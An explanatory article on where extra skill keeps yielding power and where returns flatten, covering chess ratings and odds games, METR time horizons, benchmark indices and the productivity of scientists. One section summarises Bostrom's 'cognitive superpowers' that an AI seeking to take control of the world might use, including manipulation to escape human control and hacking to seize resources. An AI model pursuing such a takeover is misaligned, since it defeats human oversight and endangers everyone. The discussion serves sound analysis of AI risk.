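# Where superhuman skill keeps yielding power and where its returns flatten

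## What are returns to skill, and what can flatten them?

Returns to skill are the extra power or output that an agent (a person, a company or a machine) gains from more skill while its other inputs stay the same. In some kinds of work, a better practitioner keeps getting better results, however good the best already are. Returns flatten where the best people already do about as well as anyone could, so that even a newcomer of far greater ability would add little. Which kinds of work have flat returns has become a practical question, because AI systems already outperform the best humans at some tasks. Researchers disagree about how much influence over the world a system would gain by outperforming them at many more, and by a wide margin.

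Skill here means how well an agent performs a given kind of task, whether through talent, practice or a fast processor. Any single performance also depends on luck, information and equipment, which is why a strong chess player sometimes loses to a weaker one. Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants in the world, including against opposition, and it can grow while individual ability stays the same. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Skill can also grow without adding power. For example, the world's fastest Rubik's cube solver has hardly more power than the tenth fastest.

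Let *s* be an agent's skill, let *x* be everything else it works with (time, money, materials, information), and let its output be *Y = f(s, x)*. The returns to skill are the change in *Y* when *s* rises and *x* stays fixed. The ceiling is the highest *Y* that any agent could reach with the same *x*, and headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. Returns flatten where *Y* levels off as *s* rises.

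How flat the curve looks depends on the unit of *Y*. The philosopher Toby Ord shows this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) by comparing two measures of reliability, the share of answers a system gets right and the average time it runs before making a mistake. When a system improves from 99% to 99.9% correct, the share of right answers rises by less than one percentage point, but the average time before a mistake grows tenfold. Whether 99% is almost perfect depends on what the result is for. If a job has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent, the same improvement raises the chance of finishing from about 37% to about 90%.

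### Two ways to have no headroom

In tic-tac-toe, two players who both play correctly always draw, and an attentive child can learn to play correctly in an afternoon. Beginners lose often, so they gain from improving until they play correctly. More skill doesn't help after that, because even a machine can do no better than draw against a player who makes no mistakes. Skill never helps in calling a fair coin toss, because everyone who calls it in advance is right half the time in the long run.

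*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of task with little or no headroom. Some are so easy that humans already do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that they have a low ceiling, meaning that even an agent with unlimited reasoning ability could not do them very well. Tasks of the second kind can seem to have a lot of headroom because people do badly at them. A person who calls coin tosses, for example, is wrong half the time but has no way to improve. Poor human results are therefore weak evidence of headroom unless something else shows that better results are possible.

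Sometimes there is evidence in advance that a machine could far exceed human skill. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), an essay from a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of arithmetic before the calculator. People can keep only a few digits in their heads, and nothing about multiplication seems to require that limit, so an observer could have guessed that a machine would do far better. The essay suggests that there is much room to improve on human performance in the domains that matter most, but it leaves the question open.

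A ceiling can also change with the information available. Someone who must call the coin before the toss has a low ceiling, which rises if they have a high-speed camera and a computer and may call while the coin is in the air. A high ceiling doesn't mean that any given agent will get near it. Ord lists limits of AI systems themselves, such as the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing, and gaps in the data they learn from. Progress could stall at any of these, well below the task's ceiling. Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and could still lose a game whose rules favoured the other side.

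In a contest, the better side wins, however small its advantage. AI Impacts observes that extra skill can remain useful in a contest for as long as the opponent keeps competing. But if prosecutors and defence lawyers both become much more capable, verdicts may stay much the same. An agent can therefore have plenty of room to outperform people at such a task even though the task yields no more than before.

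### Why the question matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question a concrete form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom considered especially important for an AI that set out to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
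- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest

Bostrom counted a machine as having a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation in that area. Whether any agent could do so depends on how much better than humans it is possible to be. If the best possible manipulator would be only slightly more effective than the best human ones, no agent could have a superpower in manipulation, however intelligent it was.

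In a review that the guide quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to a step that comes before the list, the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size and complexity that preceded humanity's rise. Davis replied that much larger increases had come earlier in evolution without any such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might have no more dominion over people than an elephant, with its much bigger brain, has over mice.

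Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets a less demanding standard than Bostrom's for its analysis of the risk that AI systems might disempower humanity. It counts a system as having "advanced capabilities" if the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, at advanced levels, "grant significant power in today's world". The examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. Carlsmith concedes that the standard is imprecise and that the power a task yields can shift dramatically as society and technology change. The standard also covers some systems that might not be very threatening.

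That was enough for Carlsmith's purpose, but the definition leaves open how much power an agent would gain from each task on the list, and how much more it would gain by being far better than the best human rather than just better. A system could qualify by excelling at research or at persuasion, and the consequences might be very different.

### Five reasons why returns flatten

**Returns flatten when a task is already done almost perfectly.** Tic-tac-toe is the purest example, but many ordinary objects also qualify. AI Impacts gives the example of a fork, which gets most of its value from having a handle with prongs on the end, and estimates that existing forks are 95% as good as they can be. A brilliant designer might improve forks faster than today's designers do, but could not make one twice as useful.

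**The outcome is irreducibly uncertain.** Irreducible uncertainty is the part of an outcome that no reasoning can predict from the information available. A coin toss called in advance is entirely uncertain in this way, but most outcomes are partly predictable. Someone who follows football closely will pick the winner of a match more often than someone who does not, because form and injuries carry information. Once a forecaster has used that information well, more skill does not improve the forecast, because the remaining uncertainty comes from deflections and refereeing errors that nobody can foresee on the morning of the match. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in the measured starting state grow exponentially, so the predictable part shrinks quickly as the forecast reaches further ahead.

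**A law of mathematics or physics sets a bound.** Suppose someone must find a whole number between 1 and 1,000 by asking yes-or-no questions. Nine answers can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 numbers, so no strategy can guarantee success in fewer than ten questions. Halving the range each time guarantees success within ten, so even a far better mathematician cannot improve on that guarantee. Physics also sets bounds. A signal that follows the Earth's surface from London to Sydney and back travels about 34,000 kilometres. Light takes 0.11 seconds to cover that distance, and no engineer can make the signal faster. But a bound can still leave plenty of headroom. If it lies far above anything people have achieved, it matters only to an agent that has already far surpassed them.

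**Each further gain in skill takes exponentially more work.** If each player in a board game has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means considering 1,000,000, a hundred times as many. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives this example and measures the effect in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, steady gains in performance required computing power to multiply. For every tenfold increase in computing power, chess programs gained about 242 points of Elo rating, which predicts results between players from the difference in their ratings. At that rate, a gain of 726 points takes a thousandfold increase.

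This means that skill takes more computing to gain. Its returns need not have fallen, since a program that gains 242 points benefits from them however much computing they took. But the curve does flatten for anyone with a limited computing budget, and how much that matters depends on how fast the budget grows. Thompson and colleagues expected progress in many fields to slow as improvements in computer hardware slowed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that the effective computing available to AI still grows about tenfold a year, combining the effects of better chips, larger investment and more efficient algorithms. While growth like that lasts, developers can keep meeting an exponentially rising need for computing.

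**Another input is scarce.** A baker with one small oven can learn to make better bread, but the oven limits how many loaves come out in an hour. An input that limits output like this is a bottleneck. Unlike mathematical and physical bounds, bottlenecks can often be widened. If the baker gets a second oven, the same skill yields more again.

### The economist's form of the question

This last reason is familiar to economists, who use "marginal returns" to mean the extra output from adding a little more of one input, such as labour, land or capital, while the others stay fixed. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little if it has run out of planes. He proposed that people talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence"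 and ask of each task how much being smarter helps, and how soon.

Amodei used the phrase to reject two opposite views. One was that a superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. The other was that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little, because data and social factors already limit progress. He expected the truth to vary by task and field. He thought other inputs, such as the speed of experiments, would limit intelligence at first, but that it would find ways around many of them over time. An economics blog post from the same month, Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, agreed with much of this but predicted slower progress, arguing that human imperfections, institutions and laws are tighter constraints than Amodei allows.

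Carlsmith thinks human cognitive abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, and Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could surpass large organisations of people, though they deny that it would be omnipotent. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think humans already perform close to the limit in forecasting world events and in persuading people to act against their own interests. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a similar view of real-world problems more broadly, but says that more computing greatly improves results on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and theorem proving.

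## What does a skill rating say about power?

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess programs are now far stronger than any human player. Chess also has the best-known numerical measure of skill, the Elo rating, so it is a good place to check how much a large lead in skill helps. The benefit varies enormously with the opponent.

### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his ratings to predict results. If player A has the rating *Ra* and player B has the rating *Rb*, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

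*E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))*

Players who do better than the formula predicts gain points, and players who do worse lose them. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. The number 400 is a convention. According to the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), the US Chess Federation already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo chose his scale so that a lead of one class gives an expected score of about 75%.

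Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives some landmarks. A beginner has a rating of around 1000 and a strong club player 1800. Kasparov stood at 2795 when he lost to Deep Blue. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, and the best engines (chess-playing programs) are above 3600. The formula turns these ratings into expected scores:

| Opponent | Carlsen at his peak (2882) | Engine (3600) |
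|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1000) | 99.998% | 99.99997% |
| Strong club player (1800) | 99.8% | 99.997% |
| Kasparov in 1997 (2795) | 62% | 99% |
| Carlsen at his peak (2882) | 50% | 98% |

The engine's extra 718 rating points turn an even match against Carlsen into a rout. Against the beginner, they add about one point to its score every 50,000 games.

Nobody has tested the formula to that many decimal places. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* describes a rule under which rating calculations count any gap above 400 points as 400. Predictions had drifted from real results even at ordinary gaps, and *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), a technical paper from the international chess federation FIDE, reports that the federation compressed its whole rating scale in March 2024 to correct this. Engines also earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so the 3600 is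 only roughly comparable with a human rating. Even with these caveats, the engine's extra points add almost nothing against a beginner, because Carlsen already scores close to the maximum of 100%.

A rating also doesn't show how far a player is from perfect play. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander suggests that if the best humans were 99% of the way to optimal chess and engines 99.9%, the engines might still win every time. Something like this may be happening. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how people measure AI progress, points out that players lose high-level games only by making clear mistakes, which humans do and engines don't. Top engines draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from lopsided ones. The stronger player also wins more reliably in tennis than the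 stronger team does in football, so a wide spread of ratings may reflect how little luck the game involves as much as differences in skill.

### Pricing skill in pawns

In a handicap game, or game "at odds", the stronger player starts without some pieces. The handicap that makes the match even measures how much material the extra skill can replace. In the notation *Y = f(s, x)*, the stronger side has more skill, *s*, and the organisers take away material, *x*, until *Y* is what it would be without the extra skill.

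Alexander writes that when a computer first beat the chess champion in 1997, handicapping it by one pawn was enough to let the best humans win again, and that the handicap needed has since risen to about 2.4 pawns. The third pawn is taking somewhat longer than the first two did, but Alexander thinks it is too early to call that a plateau.

The team behind the engine Leela Chess Zero has data to check this against, from versions built for odds games. Its *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games in which the engine started without a rook. The humans, whose ratings averaged 2166, had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. The engine moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. From these and other games, the team estimates that in slow chess, rook odds are fair against a player rated about 2400 and knight odds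 against one rated about 2600. The team values the rook at about 4 pawns in the starting position and the knight at about 3.

Those estimates imply that each pawn of handicap offsets about 200 rating points. If the same rate held at higher ratings, 2.4 pawns would be a fair handicap against a grandmaster rated about 2720, and a player at Carlsen's peak would need only about 1.6. Alexander's figure therefore looks about right for elite grandmasters in slow games, and perhaps a little high for the champion. However, this is a long extrapolation from two rough estimates, and only two of the Jerusalem games were at knight odds.

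The engine can overcome a much larger handicap in fast games. With three minutes each plus two seconds a move, it gave rook odds to grandmasters from the world's top 50 and scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive. Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, both in blitz, and drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster still. A queen is worth about 8 pawns on the Leela team's scale. So the engine's lead over the best humans grows from around two pawns to around eight as the humans get less time to think.

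Alexander also reports, without endorsing it, the AI model Claude Fable's opinion that even perfect play would be worth at most 3 to 5 pawns against grandmasters, and that no program could ever beat them at queen odds. That may be true of slow games, but it is hard to reconcile with Nakamura's drawn match.

A handicap partly measures human error. The grandmaster Sadler writes that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension, and that the engine must often accept an even worse position to get winning chances. A perfect defender with an extra rook would win. In Jerusalem, a second engine scored the accuracy of the players' moves. Nobody who scored below 97% won, and some players lost with 90 to 92% after the engine they were playing kept the position complicated until they made mistakes.

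Training specifically for odds games also helps. Leela Chess Zero (2024) describes a network trained this way that beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, at 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. The team expects its odds engines to improve much faster than anyone can still improve at standard chess. But a large enough material handicap can still outweigh the engine's skill. Leela Chess Zero (2026) reports that the international master Kacper Drozdowski convincingly beat the engine in test games when it gave up both knights, at three minutes plus one second a move. The organisers removed the extra second for the public challenge.

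### Error rates over long chains

An Elo gap can make a nearly useless lead look large. Percentages can do the reverse. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy already made a large difference to a job of 100 steps. Under the same assumptions, it turns near-certain failure at a job of 1,000 steps into a fair chance of success:

*0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004*

*0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37*

The 99% agent finishes about once in 23,000 attempts and the 99.9% agent more than once in three. Improving further to 99.99% raises the chance to about 90%, leaving little more to gain. More generally, with a small error rate *e* and *n* steps, the chance of finishing is close to *exp(−en)*. Improvement helps most when the error rate is near one in *n*, because an agent with a much higher rate almost always fails even after it improves, and one with a much lower rate rarely failed before.

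Agents in the real world can also notice and repair their mistakes. If the 99% agent catches nine out of ten of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and it finishes as often as its more accurate rival. This matters for AI agents because, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed, they often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

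### METR's time horizon

One way to express reliability is the length of job that an agent finishes half the time. In the example above, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a similar measure but counts human working time instead of steps, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, rather than how long the agent works, since the agent is usually several times faster than a person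 on the tasks it completes.

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated the leading models' horizon at about 50 minutes and found that most of the gains up to then came from greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Individual estimates can be very noisy. Cotra (2026) describes one in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the older task set contained few tasks that long.

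A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability fails about half its attempts at tasks of that length, which is one reason the figure does not mean it can replace an employee for three days. If failures arrived at a constant rate, as in the chain of 1,000 steps, its horizon would be about 9 hours at 80% reliability and 23 minutes at 99%. METR publishes no 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Real failures are also more concentrated in particular tasks than the calculation assumes. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

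The tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or an outside contractor, who lacks an experienced colleague's context. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result rather than just whether it passes automatic tests. METR's November update included some work requiring judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

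Even on the tasks METR uses, hours are an odd unit of ability. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if ability were proportional to the horizon, this one release would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. The essay favors a different reading, that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady improvement in a model shows up as exponential growth in hours. Both readings fit the same data, and we can't tell from either what someone could do with the extra ability.

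### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. The mathematics resembles Elo's, with benchmarks as the models' opponents. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is *σ(α(C − D))*, where *σ* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

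Epoch calls the absolute values "meaningless by themselves". It set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and there is no maximum. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174. On this scale, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The apparent acceleration may come partly from the tests. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived at about the same time, and the y-axis essay argues that they separate reasoning models more sharply than older benchmarks do.

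A single number also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee rates Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164, so the overall score would mislead someone choosing a model for programming.

Converting the index into something more tangible has proved unreliable. When Epoch launched it, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so at that rate a score of 174 would mean about 64 hours, more than twice the longest horizon METR reported in November. (METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which may account for some of the difference.)

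Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger complaint, using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as the one Google observed. A twofold error in the conversion would explain little of that gap. Much of it probably exists because a company's daily work differs from a benchmark, as METR itself warns. Epoch has encountered this difference too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

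Both measures also differ from influence in that benchmarks and METR's tasks mostly have no opponent. A company whose model gains 14 points can do new things, but it may be no better placed against its competitors if their models gain 14 points in the same year.

### What a conversion needs

To get from a rating to an amount of power, one needs facts that the rating leaves out. In a contest with a prize *S* that an agent enters *n* times, the gain from improving its skill from *s₁* to *s₂* is

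*gain = n × S × (P(s₂, o) − P(s₁, o))*

where *P* is the expected share of the prize and *o* is the opponent's skill.

Suppose two chess players compete for $1,000, which goes to the winner or is split if they draw. A player whose rating rises from 2882 to 3600 increases their expected winnings against Carlsen from $500 to $984. Against the beginner, the same improvement adds about two cents. If the prize were $1 billion, it would add about $19,000 against the beginner, so even a tiny change in the odds can be worth having when enough is at stake.

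*P* jumps when skill crosses a threshold. The Jerusalem players who reached 92% accuracy did no better than those who reached 90%, since both lost, but a few more points would have won the game. A simulated attack on a computer network can likewise fail at its last step. Extra skill may make no difference below a threshold or well above it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes the second case in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), which says that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that the difference matters when a task is very hard, complex or long.

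Repetition can make up for having only a small lead. A player who is 70 rating points ahead has an expected score of 60%. If there are no draws and the games are independent, that player has a 60% chance of winning a single game, but about a 98% chance of winning the majority of a 101-game match. A 98% chance of winning a single game would require a lead of about 700 points. A trader whose forecasts are slightly better than the market's benefits from repetition in the same way, as long as other people keep taking the bets.

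## Do exceptional scientists and inventors show that intelligence keeps paying?

Benchmarks and chess ratings measure performance at set tasks. The careers of scientists and inventors come closer to measuring power, because they show what people of different ability discovered and built. All humans have much the same kind of brain, yet a few researchers produce many times as much as their colleagues. Some people infer from this that intelligence has very high returns. They argue that if a small difference in ability separates an average physicist from a great one, an agent far more able than the great physicist should achieve much more.

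Output clearly varies enormously among scientists and inventors. Showing that ability causes most of this variation is harder, and showing that the pattern continues beyond the human range is harder still. Ability here means what cognitive tests measure, which helps with many tasks but is not the same as skill at any one of them.

### How gaps in output become so large

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two and one had ten. If nobody publishes more than 100 papers, this rule implies that the 6% of authors with ten or more write about 45% of the total. A distribution like this, in which a few members account for a large share of the total, is called heavy-tailed.

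William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested in 1957 how such gaps could arise between people who are not very different. To publish a paper, a researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write well, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist through the revisions. Shockley's model multiplies these eight factors together. A researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at all of them publishes

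*1.5⁸ ≈ 26*

times as much. The model also predicts the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so output should be log-normal (its logarithm should follow a bell curve). *Leaky Pipelines*, a collection of notes on processes of this kind, points out that a log-normal sometimes fits better than the power laws, such as Lotka's, that people have proposed for the same data. Both have a few people far ahead of everyone else.

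The 26-fold lead depends on being better at all eight factors. Someone who is 50% better only at choosing problems publishes 50% more, and someone who is 50% better at four factors publishes about five times as much. Several of the factors, such as persistence and the determination to submit, have little to do with intelligence. So in the model, intelligence has high returns only if it improves many of the factors at once.

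### What childhood tests predict

One way to find out how much ability matters is to test people before they have produced anything and then see what they achieve. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth did this with American children who, by age 13, had scored in the top 1% for their age on the SAT, a university entrance exam. In *Intellectual Precocity*, the study's directors, Lubinski and Benbow (2021), explain that testing early is essential because by 17 or 18 nearly all these children would have scored close to the maximum, and their scores would no longer have shown the differences between them.

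The study divided more than 2,300 participants into quarters by their scores and looked at their achievements over 25 years later. People in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a publication, a patent or an income in the top 5%. The study and a similar search at Duke University also followed children with a mathematical or verbal score in the top 1 in 10,000. The results for patents were as follows:

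| Group | Share with at least one patent |
|---|---|
| General population | about 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 4.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 13.2% |
| Top 1 in 10,000, original study | 15% |
| Top 1 in 10,000, Duke | 9% |

Ability continues to matter within the top 1%. A better degree doesn't explain the whole effect, since *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* reports that patents and publications rose with early maths scores among participants with the same level of degree.

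The last two rows of the table show little or no further increase, but they are hard to interpret. Many of the children in those rows qualified through their verbal scores and went into law or writing, where people rarely patent anything. Counting people with at least one patent also leaves out how many patents each person has, and one Duke participant has 43. Lubinski and Benbow report that, on most measures, these children achieved more than typical members of the top 1%.

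Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, review the evidence and find little support for some psychologists' proposal that ability stops helping creative work above a certain threshold. But they also report that in the general population, cognitive test scores correlate with creative achievement at only 0.16, or 0.21 after correcting for unreliable measurement. The corrected figure means that test scores account for about 4% of the variation in achievement. That may be too low for the highest levels of science, because most of the studies relied on self-reports and the analysis left out gifted samples. Still, ability can help at every level even if other causes explain most of the differences in achievement between people.

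Results from Finland, where most men take a cognitive test during military service, are similar. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that matched the test scores with patent records. About 7% of men with the highest score in visual puzzles were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median, and the share rose all the way up the scale.

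Part of that gap may come from upbringing. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues studied 1.45 million Finns in *2022 Klein Lecture Parental Education and Invention* and found that having a parent with a master's degree greatly increased the chance of becoming an inventor. To separate the effect of education from that of other family traits, they used the distance to the nearest university, which affects whether parents get a degree but should have little direct effect on whether their children invent. Educated parents may also raise their children's test scores, so the effects of ability and background are hard to separate in these data.

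### High earners in Sweden and Finland

The best-known evidence that ability stops mattering comes from a study of pay. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the military test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean (roughly the 84th percentile). The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability". The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their test scores.

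These results show how able high earners are, not how much being more able raises a person's pay. Suppose that 1,000 very able people each have a 10% chance of getting a top job, and 9,000 others each have a 1% chance. The very able are ten times as likely to succeed, yet 90 of the 190 people who get top jobs come from the other group. If luck then decides which of the 190 earn the most, average ability will not rise with pay among them. The Swedish plateau could arise this way even if every increase in ability improved a person's prospects.

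The Swedish scores also come in only nine bands. The top band starts 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and contains about 4% of the population, so a 1-in-25 score and a 1-in-10,000 score both fall in it. The American study found its differences within about the top 1%.

Terviö repeated the Swedish analysis on Finnish data covering about six times as many men and found no plateau. The two countries' graphs look very similar below the top tenth of earners. Within the top tenth, the Finnish curve gets steeper where the Swedish one goes flat. In Finland, 29% of the top 1% of earners were in the highest test band. Terviö also reversed the axes to plot earnings against ability, which comes closer to measuring returns. Earnings rose with ability across the whole range, and faster near the top.

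Terviö calls the disagreement a mystery. The countries may classify business owners' income differently, or future top earners may have put less effort into the test in Sweden. The Finnish paper is a preliminary draft, but it uses the same method on a larger sample, and its result makes the Swedish plateau weak evidence for a general limit. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where one of the Swedish study's researchers works, cautions that the study's findings may not apply to women, other countries or other kinds of ability.

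### Talent, fame and luck

Pay is a crude measure of a scientist's work, and so is the number of patents. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues used citations instead, following thousands of scientific careers. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which suggests that luck decides when a breakthrough comes. But some scientists' papers consistently attracted more citations than others'. The researchers explained both facts with a simple model:

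*c = Q × p*

Here *c* is the number of citations a paper receives, *p* is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone, and *Q* is a fixed number for each scientist. With equal luck, a scientist with twice the *Q* gets twice the citations. *Author Impact* (2020), a survey of ways to measure researchers' influence, gives the formula for estimating it:

*Q = exp(average of ln c − average of ln p)*

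The first average is over the scientist's own papers and the second is over the whole population. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over a long career, leaving the scientist's own contribution. According to the survey, *Q* predicts a scientist's later impact. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted the same model to careers outside science and got consistent results. *Q* is less useful for following one person over time because, as *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) points out, it describes differences between scientists and leaves out changes within a career, such as a spell of unusually successful work.

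Talent is one possible cause of a stable *Q*, but a famous name, a large laboratory or a post at a leading university could also bring a scientist more citations on every paper. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) tries to explain citation patterns without talent. In an older model of this kind, authors cite a few papers at random and copy some of the references they find there. A paper with many citations appears in many reference lists, so later authors copy it more often. Simkin concedes that Sinatra's findings contradict the older model, but reports that an upgraded version produces patterns similar to those Sinatra found.

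A heavy tail can arise even among identical people, as Derek Price showed in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In the simplest case, each person draws at random from an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red counts as a success, and the ball goes back with another red one, so the chance of success rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one success and to 3/4 after two. If each career ends at the first black ball, the chance of at least *n* successes is 1/(*n* + 1). Out of 10,000 identical people, about 5,000 never succeed and about 99 succeed at least 100 times. For large *n*, the number with exactly *n* successes falls off as 1/*n*², as in Lotka's law.

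Price called this cumulative advantage, and because of it Lotka's law is not evidence for large differences in ability. The childhood tests are better evidence because 13-year-olds don't yet have scientific reputations. Cumulative advantage can still magnify the effect of ability on output. If a slightly more able student has a slightly better chance of an early success, and that success brings funding and colleagues, a small difference in ability can lead to a large difference in output by retirement.

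### What a star adds

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined what coauthors lost when 112 eminent life scientists died suddenly while still active. If the most productive scientists owed everything to fame, their colleagues would lose little except favours when they died. The study used sudden deaths because good scientists tend to pick good collaborators, so comparing people who work with stars to people who don't would reveal little about cause and effect. Economists have used the same method to study national leaders. The sample contained 5,267 pairings of a star with a coauthor, and each coauthor was matched with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator had not died.

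After the star's death, coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8%, weighting papers by the journal's standing, and it did not recover. The drop took three or four years to become clear, as one would expect if the coauthors were using up the star's last ideas. Output fell by 12.2% among coauthors whose topics were most similar to the star's. Coauthors lost more when the star was highly cited, but not when the star was especially well funded or had connections to the panels that award government grants. This suggests that the stars had supplied ideas, although the researchers could test only some of the ways a powerful friend might help.

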